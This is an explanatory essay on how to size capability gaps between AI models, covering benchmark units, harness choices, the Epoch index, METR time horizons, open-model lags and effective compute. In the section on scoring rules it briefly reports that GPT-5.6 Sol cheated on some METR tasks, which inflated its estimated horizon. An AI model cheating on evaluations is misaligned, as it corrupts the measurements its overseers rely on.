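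Vaintrob is more comfortable with measures that estimate something in the world, such as how long people need for the tasks a model can usually complete, how much faster people work with AI help, how many steps ahead a system can plan, how much text it can take in at once, and how much profit it makes. She also accepts measures whose unit comes from the activity itself, such as Elo ratings, the number of turns a model needs to learn to coordinate with copies of itself, and Brier scores, which grade probability forecasts. She thinks a carefully sampled collection of tasks may also work, and mentions GDPval, which compares AI output with human work on a sample of professional tasks.

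These units are easier to interpret, but not all of them support percentages. Profits can be negative, and a system that goes from losing $100 to earning $100 has no sensible percentage gain. Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Halving the time a person needs for a task gives a true ratio, but only of working time on that task.

One reader replied that the percentage of right answers on a test people take seriously is already a fairly natural measure, since employers use such tests to sort people into jobs. But a test can do that just by ranking people correctly, as with IQ and school results.

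Another reader proposed applying Elo ratings across benchmarks. Each benchmark would count as a contest between every pair of models, won by the one with the higher score. The resulting unit has a clear meaning, the odds that one model outscores another on a benchmark from the collection. But the reader acknowledged that the method needs many benchmarks and ignores the size of each win. If B beats A by one point on all of 20 benchmarks, no finite rating gap fits the results. If C beats A by 40 points on 15 of them and loses narrowly on the other five, C gets a lead of only 191 points. Several near-copies of one benchmark would also count as several wins. Vaintrob has a similar worry about combining benchmarks in general, that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may amount to something like three independent pieces of evidence.

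### What exactly is being compared

Comparing A and B also requires each name to refer to something definite. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for the model on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, all of which humans can solve.

The scores differ mainly because of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness instead preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

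| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Adapter score higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 57 percent |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 66 percent |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 82 percent |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 155 percent |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 460 percent |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 175 percent |

The model has the same name in every row. These scores reflect how few actions a system needs as well as whether it finishes, so a score of 99.9 percent does not mean 999 successes in 1,000 attempts, and converting the scores into odds would be a mistake.

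Comparing scores from different harnesses produces a misleading gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, set Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score is almost 13 times as high, but Sol's came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 percent, about 8 times Sol's score. OpenAI already had evidence that the harness mattered for Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, describes how retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations let it solve all six levels of a game. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level.

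The right harness depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its company designed for it. A customer who will use those features has good reason to care about the Provider Adapter result.

Comparisons with people need the same care. Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, took 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. This percentage has a clear meaning because actions are a count, but the baseline for each level is the median among only the people who completed it. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up where it could write and run its own code, and attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human participants had no such tools.

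## How AI capability indices and time horizons size a gap

A benchmark can measure the gap between two systems only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable than the first. Researchers address this problem with capability indices, which combine results from many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one number, and time horizons, which describe a system by the length of the tasks it can complete. The two measures can give very different percentages for the same pair of models. In November 2026 the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 3 percent ahead of the next one. Epoch AI estimates that this gap corresponds roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

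### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks together

The ECI uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
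- α (alpha) is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model scores 73 percent when it is one unit above the benchmark, 88 percent when it is two units above, and 27 percent when it is one unit below. This is the item response model in which questions differ in sharpness, with a whole benchmark in place of each question. The researchers work with average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions.

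The formula lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark and a middle model scores 73 percent, which puts the middle model one unit ahead. On a harder benchmark, the middle model scores 27 percent and a new model scores 50 percent, so the new model is one unit ahead of the middle one and two units ahead of the old one. This assumes that α is 1 for both benchmarks. If α is 2 for the harder one, the same scores put the new model only half a unit ahead of the middle one, so the method also has to estimate α for every benchmark.

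The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802, so about four-fifths were missing. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. The researchers think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

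Epoch AI now calculates the published index from 41 benchmarks. The method assumes that one number can represent a model's capability, which its designers say is not strictly true.

### A zero and a unit chosen by hand

As in other item response models of this kind, the scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Predictions stay the same after adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or after halving them all and doubling every α.

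Somebody therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its α at 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, to put the values in a convenient range. The 130 belongs to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a table Epoch AI compiled in September 2026. The table gives error margins for nearly every other model but none for these two, because their scores are fixed by definition.

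The choice changes every percentage:

| Scale | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published index | 150 | 130 | 15 percent |
| Scale in the paper | 2.65 | 1.81 | 46 percent |
| Scale in the paper, with zero moved to GPT-4 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 400 percent |

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134 on the index and 1.97 in the paper, so GPT-5 leads it by 12 percent on the index and 35 percent in the paper. The paper's figure is for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while the index table lists only "GPT-5", and Epoch had added more data by the time it made the table. These differences are much too small to explain why one scale gives 15 percent and the other 46.

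Comparisons between differences change much less from one scale to the other. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 19 percent of the way from the June version to GPT-5 on the paper's scale, and 21 percent of the way on the published index.

### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI says that absolute ECI values are meaningless and that only comparisons between models are informative. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about do not necessarily rise in step with the index.

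Part of this claim follows from the formula, because on any one benchmark, ten extra points multiply a model's predicted odds of success by the same factor whatever its starting score. The formula doesn't show that the two rises are equally impressive, since people may be impressed by things the odds don't measure.

A gap in index points is easier to interpret when converted into scores on a benchmark the reader knows. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows the score expected at each index level. In its data, GPT-5 nano at high reasoning effort has an index score of 138.8 and solves 8 percent of FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an index score of 142.0 and solves 19 percent. GPT-5 mini leads by 2 percent on the index but solves more than twice as many problems. On a benchmark where both models score close to 100 percent, their scores would barely differ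 despite the same index gap.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in units of human working time. It has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. This is the system's 50 percent time horizon. The curve is again logistic, and one can write it as

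odds of success = (horizon ÷ task length)^α

If α is 1, this is Rasch's formula for tests, with minutes as the unit of both ability and difficulty. A system with a horizon of 60 minutes then has an even chance of completing a 60-minute task. It has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance, of completing a 15-minute task, and a 20 percent chance of completing a four-hour one.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and the system may take much more or less time. A system with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day's office work, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR has repeatedly warned that results on such tasks do not carry over directly to other work.

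Time has a true zero, so ratios between horizons are meaningful, but they depend on the chosen success rate. METR put the 50 percent horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, at 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, which is about 2.5 times as long. At an 80 percent success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about 1.4 times as long as Opus 4.5's. The ratio between two systems is the same at every success rate only if their success rates fall equally steeply with each doubling of task length.

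### How index points translate into task length

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* connects the two measures. The researchers took the models that METR had tested, used about 60 percent of them to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked the line on the rest. The result was

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The line accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually accounted for less, with a median of 62 percent among the 18 that had enough data for the same exercise.

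Because capability is in the exponent, adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a capability of 1.81, has a predicted horizon of about 8 minutes. GPT-5, with 2.65, has one of about 181 minutes, 22 times as long. GPT-5's lead is therefore 15 percent on the published index, 46 percent on the paper's scale and about 2,100 percent in predicted task length.

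The formula gives a doubling of the horizon for every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 points on the published index. Epoch AI uses a rounder figure and says that at the time of the index's launch, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling. With that figure, the leads convert as follows:

| Lead in index points | Lead in percent over a model at 150 | Horizon longer by |
|---|---|---|
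| 1 | 0.7 percent | 15 percent |
| 2 | 1.3 percent | 32 percent |
| 5 | 3.3 percent | 100 percent |
| 10 | 6.7 percent | 300 percent |
| 20 | 13.3 percent | 1,500 percent |

The two Opus models show how rough the conversion is. In Epoch AI's September table, Opus 4.5 scores 149.97 and Opus 4.6 scores 154.98, a gap of almost exactly 5 points. Under the rule, the horizon should double, but METR's estimates rise by a factor of 2.5 at 50 percent success and 1.4 at 80 percent.

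### The two leading models in November 2026

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, passing the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 5-point lead is 3 percent of Astra's score, and it corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon if the relationship between points and time horizon has held since the index launched.

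Whether the gap is real depends on the scores' margins of error. Epoch AI's September table gave the strongest models 90 percent intervals of about three points either side of the score. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If Fable 5.2 and Astra have margins of this size and their errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. A gap of 5 points is only slightly larger than that, and its 90 percent interval runs from about 0.8 to 9.2 points. In time horizons, that range runs from about 12 percent longer to about 3.6 times as long.

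Two months earlier, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. That two-point lead is 1.2 percent on the index and corresponds to a time horizon about 32 percent longer, but it is smaller than the 4.2-point margin of error, so either model could have been ahead. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

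Epoch has since changed its statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new version as a way to get better-justified margins and compare models directly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new method gives Astra a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1 and a 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The 99 percent figure looks surprising because the earlier gap was only two points. Astra's score had meanwhile risen to 169, which may explain part of it. Two models' scores can also share errors. If the method overestimates the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, both scores go up and the difference between them barely changes. Their intervals can therefore overlap even when the data show clearly which model is better.

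A 99 percent probability that a system is ahead doesn't measure the size of its lead. With enough data, Epoch could be 99 percent sure that a system was ahead even if its lead was only half a point.

### Choices that move the gap

The publisher of an index can widen or close a gap by changing which benchmarks it includes. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* described Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as performing similarly on the Artificial Analysis index. A few days later, in September, after revising the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53 points, 6 more than Sol, which is a lead of 13 percent.

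The ECI has a comparable weakness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give its questions about twice as much weight. Models that do well on those questions would then score higher, even though the questions and answers were the same. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds results for other models, because the method estimates everything at once. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise their models for certain benchmarks, which makes those models look more capable than they are.

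Perfect scores are a problem because they correspond to infinite log-odds. One remedy is to clip the score, replacing 100 percent with a slightly lower value. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out the effect of this choice on the new version of the index. The choice could matter because a score of 99 percent corresponds to log-odds of 4.6 and a score of 99.9 percent to 6.9, and the test result gives no reason to prefer either value.

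The settings users choose can also create or remove a gap. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 still led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum reasoning effort, but one setting lower it tied with its rivals at 62.

### The assumed curve sets the distances

In August 2026 a critic argued that neither the ECI nor the time horizon measures how much more capable one system is than another. The objection to the ECI starts with the logistic curve, which Epoch assumed because it is simple and roughly matches how benchmark scores rise over time.

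If three models score 27, 50 and 88 percent on the same benchmark, the step from the second model to the third is twice as large as the step from the first to the second on a logistic curve. Statisticians also use S-shaped curves that approach one end faster than the other. On one of these, the second step is 1.4 times the first, and on its mirror image it is 2.7 times. The order of the models is the same on all three curves. The equal steps of deviation IQ likewise depend on a bell curve that the test makers chose.

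The critic concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. Replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with the originals, so a graph of progress would look much the same. This is somewhat reassuring for people who study long trends, but a different curve could still change the distance between two particular models while barely changing the graph.

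The distances between models depend more on another of Epoch's assumptions, that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, though benchmarks can differ in difficulty and sharpness. On each of the 41 benchmarks, a rise from 27 to 50 percent must then represent as much progress as a rise from 73 to 88 percent. But a real benchmark might consist mostly of routine problems with a few extremely hard ones, so that the last ten percentage points take more improvement than the first fifty. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

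Somebody could try to avoid this by building benchmarks that all meet Rasch's conditions, but the resulting scale would still measure success at benchmark questions rather than ability in general.

### Benchmarks built around the models

AI benchmarks, unlike temperature measurements, depend on what their designers expect of the next models, because a benchmark is useful only if it can tell current and upcoming models apart. The critic thinks this makes it hard to know whether a change in the index comes from the models or the tests.

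Suppose AI progress slows down, and designers respond with benchmarks that each cover a narrower range of ability. Models would still rise from near zero to near 100 percent on each new benchmark, and at a glance progress would look as fast as ever. Epoch's method can in principle detect the slowdown, because it estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models. But that estimate assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape.

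The dispute matters most for the period since 2024. Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for other models. If a point always means the same amount of capability, progress became more than twice as fast. The critic argues that part of the acceleration could come from testing models on their strengths. Many new benchmarks came out in the same period, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. By Epoch's own estimates, the benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones.

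Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats the agreement as support for its own result. The critic doubts that the two are independent. METR's shortest tasks are single steps in software work, while its longer ones require many steps in a row and so separate models more sharply. Models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time the acceleration appears, which could explain it. The critic calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, but the possibility weakens the case for treating the index and the horizon as independent evidence of the same change.

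Epoch could answer that all measurement starts this way. One reader of the critique replied that people have found ways to measure and predict in complex situations before. The critic's own example is temperature. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same way, and physicists spent a long time refining both instruments and theory before they arrived at the modern scale. AI researchers may manage the same, but they start from a worse position. The thermometer readings differed only a little, whereas the ECI rises roughly linearly and the time horizon grows exponentially. AI researchers also have no equivalent of the freezing and boiling points of water, which gave everyone the same two points for checking their instruments.

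### Does a doubled horizon mean doubled capability?

Unlike the index, the time horizon has no arbitrary zero, but it is still misleading to treat minutes of task length as amounts of capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes to it. If minutes measured capability, that one update to one company's model would be a bigger advance than everything AI researchers had achieved before it, from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

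Any exponential trend produces such results, so this one need not reflect an unusually good update or the large uncertainty at the top of METR's range. Measured the same way, the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also bigger than everything before it, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Taking the logarithm of the horizon removes the oddity. The Opus update then counts as 1.3 doublings in a long series, which is close to its size on the index.

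The critic thinks the logarithm is the more natural choice because the time a person needs for a problem grows roughly exponentially as the problem gets harder for them. An adult without training may need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student solves in an hour, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times as capable. Similarly, METR's staff finished tasks from METR's own code about ten times as fast as the people METR had recruited to establish how long the tasks take. The staff already knew the code, and nobody would take the factor of ten as a measure of their ability. If an AI system improves steadily, its horizon will then grow exponentially simply because harder tasks take people exponentially longer.

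There is a reasonable argument for using the plain number of minutes to measure usefulness. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that completes tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much. But there is little evidence for this so far. While the longest horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, software developers in METR's studies went from being about 20 percent slower with AI help to about 20 percent faster, and the second figure comes with many caveats.

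Better results can also lower the estimate. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes reduces its 50 percent horizon by about a quarter. This happens because METR fits a single curve to all the tasks, and failures on easy tasks make that curve flatter. Turning them into successes makes the curve steeper, so it drops below 50 percent at a shorter task length.

Scoring rules matter even more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At 5 index points per doubling, that would be 23 points on the ECI, nearly the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

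## Gaps measured in time, computing power and money

Months, arithmetic operations and dollars are attractive units for the gap between two AI systems because they have true zeros, which makes percentages of them meaningful. They measure how long a capability took to arrive, how much computing or money went into producing it, or how much it earns, but not the capability itself. One laboratory can be twice as far behind the leader as another without its system being half as capable in any sense.

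### Estimating a lag

Most lag estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The lag is the time since the best closed model was last no better than today's best open model.

This method uses only the order of the scores. If Epoch AI squared every score on its capabilities index, the percentages and the distances between models would change, but the lags would not. Objections to the index's zero, unit and assumed curve therefore matter much less for lags.

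In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, and by 8 points on the index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

The number of months depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on its release in November 2025, so on a strict comparison Kimi K2.6 was more than six months behind in late May. Epoch's main estimate is more lenient because the scores have margins of error. Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the scores each time, and counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If Kimi K2.6 passes that test against every leading model released before February 2026 and fails it against the next ones, its lag is less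 than four months.

Epoch's average lag is six months under the strict rule and four under the lenient one. The strict figure fits better with the 8-point gap, since the best scores were rising by about 14 points a year and at that rate took almost seven months to rise by 8. Under the lenient rule, noisier data produce shorter lags, because having less data about a model makes it harder to show that the model is behind.

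### One model, several lags

Lags also differ between kinds of task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On simulated attacks with many steps, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

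The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise puts the model level with Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity, but overall only level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Newer estimates vary just as much. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, Barry applied an index built from cybersecurity benchmarks to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Most recently, on 3 December, Raschka (2026) put two open models 93 and 177 days behind in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

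| Date | Source | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | capabilities index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | capabilities index | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| July 2026 | AISI | cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | overall capability | 6 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
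| December 2026 | Raschka | earlier scores of closed models | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the rows differ in their tests, their models and their rules for catching up.

A three-month lag can look large in points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65, which is 38 percent higher. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as it becomes harder for their developers to rent advanced chips and train on the outputs of Western models, but this is a forecast based on supply conditions, not a measurement.

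### Why the true lead may be longer

These estimates count from release dates, but some companies release finished models sooner than others. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. Suppose a closed model comes out three months after it is finished, and an open model that matches it comes out a few days after it is finished. If the open model's release is four months after the closed one's, its developers were about seven months behind.

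Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. One comparison found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from the testing, since private testers often use outside companies to host open models, and a poor host can lower a model's scores.

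The follower's lag can also differ from the leader's lead. The lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader is at 158 points, the follower is at 150, and the leader gained its last 8 points in six months. The lag is six months. If the follower improves by 8 points a year, the lead is a year.

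AISI cares about the forward-looking figure because it estimates how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can download an equally capable model. But AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cybersecurity index. Models that had stayed four months behind during ordinary progress could take much longer to match such a jump.

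### Converting months into points

The conversion between months and points depends on how fast AI is improving, so the table below shows three speeds. The first was typical of models without step-by-step reasoning, the second is close to the recent rate on the Epoch index, and the third is three times the second. The table's third column uses Epoch's rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every 5 points.

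| Speed of progress | A three-month lead in points | Leader's time horizon longer by | Time that a 4-point gap represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 1.5 | 23 percent | 35 weeks |
| 15 points a year | 3.75 | 68 percent | 14 weeks |
| 45 points a year | 11.25 | 376 percent | 5 weeks |

If the rate of progress triples, a three-month lead grows from less than 4 points to more than 11, and a 4-point lead falls from about 14 weeks to about 5. A three-month lead can therefore be a small difference in capability at one time and a large one at another.

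Whether the lag in months or the gap in points stays constant depends on how the follower improves. If the follower copies the leader's methods and always needs three months to do so, the lag stays the same and faster progress widens the gap in points. If both laboratories make their own discoveries and speed up equally, the lag shrinks but the gap in points stays the same, so the shorter lag doesn't mean that the follower is any closer in capability.

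This matters for AISI's finding that the cybersecurity lag fell from between 6 and 10 months in 2025 to between 4 and 7 months. In a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder, time horizons on offensive cybersecurity tasks doubled every 9.8 months when measured since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, or one doubling at the faster pace, so closed models' horizons were about twice as long. At the slower pace, an eight-month lag would have made them only about 1.8 times as long. A lag can therefore fall by more than two months while the ratio between the systems' time horizons grows.

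A gap on a capability scale can also be converted into months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of one another on its own scale. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is about 4.4 months of progress. The paper concludes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were probably a few months apart.

### Effective compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can be compared by percentages, but it is a poor guide to capability on its own. Epoch AI lists about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which was released half a year later. Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute, but the two models' index scores differ by less than one point. Epoch labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference in compute.

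One reason for such differences is that training methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a new method needs than an old one to produce the same performance. If last year's methods needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain score and this year's need 10²⁵, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute combines the two factors:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

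If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations and this year's methods has the same effective compute as one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and last year's methods.

We can express a lag in time as a ratio of effective compute. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, and two laboratories have equal training budgets but one uses methods that are four months old. Four months is a third of a year, so the leader has between 3^(1/3) and 6^(1/3) times as much effective compute, or 1.4 to 1.8 times. The follower could match it by spending 40 to 80 percent more on training. If the leader's budget is also growing, the ratio is larger. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), estimates that overall progress multiplies effective compute by about 15 each year, or about 2.5 every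 four months.

These ratios depend on the task, though not on where an index puts its zero. Teaching a model to use a calculator may improve its arithmetic as much as a huge increase in training would, without improving its translations. The same improvement then has a large effective-compute value on an arithmetic benchmark and none on a translation benchmark. The measure fails if a new method achieves something the old one could not achieve with any amount of compute, because the ratio is then infinite.

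Two laboratories with the same total compute can get quite different results, depending on how they use it. Some compute goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and some to letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers. By one estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning brings the same improvement as three times as much reasoning.

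### From compute to human ability

Greenblatt guesses that once AI systems match top human professionals, a tenfold increase in effective compute could simultaneously triple the number of copies of a system, make them 1.25 times as fast, and improve their rank among human professionals by a factor of 20. An example of that improvement in rank is going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best. For a system that is already the best, he imagines choosing the best person from many copies of Earth.

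A lead of four months, or 2.5 times the effective compute, would then mean about 1.5 times as many copies, 9 percent more speed and a rank about three times better. If the follower's system matched the tenth-best researcher in the world, the leader's would match the third-best.

He prefers a second version that uses standard deviations instead of rank. Each tenfold increase then adds about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, plus the same extra copies and speed. The four-month lead would be worth about half a standard deviation.

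The evidence for this conversion is thin, and Greenblatt says his estimate has huge error bars. He based it partly on exams that people also take. GPT-4 beat its predecessor, GPT-3.5, by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a US college admission test, and by 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school. He thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, so these two results are consistent with about 0.3 to 1.4 standard deviations per tenfold step. Training curves for AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, suggest 2 to 4, and the correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6. Clean examples are also scarce, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as perhaps the only model that was solidly a tenfold step.

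Greenblatt's two versions roughly agree for small steps near the top of the human range, then diverge. Six tenfold steps from a system slightly below the best person in a profession of two million lead, by rank, to the best professional from about a million Earths. By standard deviations, they lead to a system about 11 standard deviations above the median, a level that a bell curve would produce in one person in more than 10²¹ Earths. Greenblatt doesn't mean either figure literally, since he expects human variation to extend no further than 7 to 9 standard deviations. He thinks the rank version is too slow beyond the human range, because the best Go program he thinks people could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

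Both versions also assume that more ability keeps being useful. Greenblatt notes that the best AI researchers seem to achieve far more than typical ones, which suggests that returns don't diminish right away. But six standard deviations beyond the best human is a larger gap than the one between the median professional and the best, and he accepts that returns could diminish sharply just above the level of the best humans.

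### What buyers pay and what workers produce

The critic who doubted the index and the time horizon thinks economic measures are the least bad alternative. The amount people will pay for an upgraded model shows how much the upgrade is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. Economic figures also need less interpretation. A doubling of unemployment would clearly matter, but it is hard to say whether an Epoch index of 300 would. Most accounts of how AI might transform the world also involve drastic changes to the economy along the way.

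The critic also objects to these measures. AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to detect, so the conclusion depends on which economic measure is used. Some of the demand may depend on subsidised prices, or on AI companies and their suppliers financing one another. If AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that total spending rises. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, a slight advantage can also look enormous when measured by revenue.

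Prices are also a weak measure of the gap between systems when they are compared only on tasks that both can solve, because a capability gap shows on the tasks that only one can solve. AISI compared the costs of two pairs of models on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, cost $0.28, so the closed model was about 45 times as expensive. This ratio is the right comparison for a buyer who needs only such tasks.

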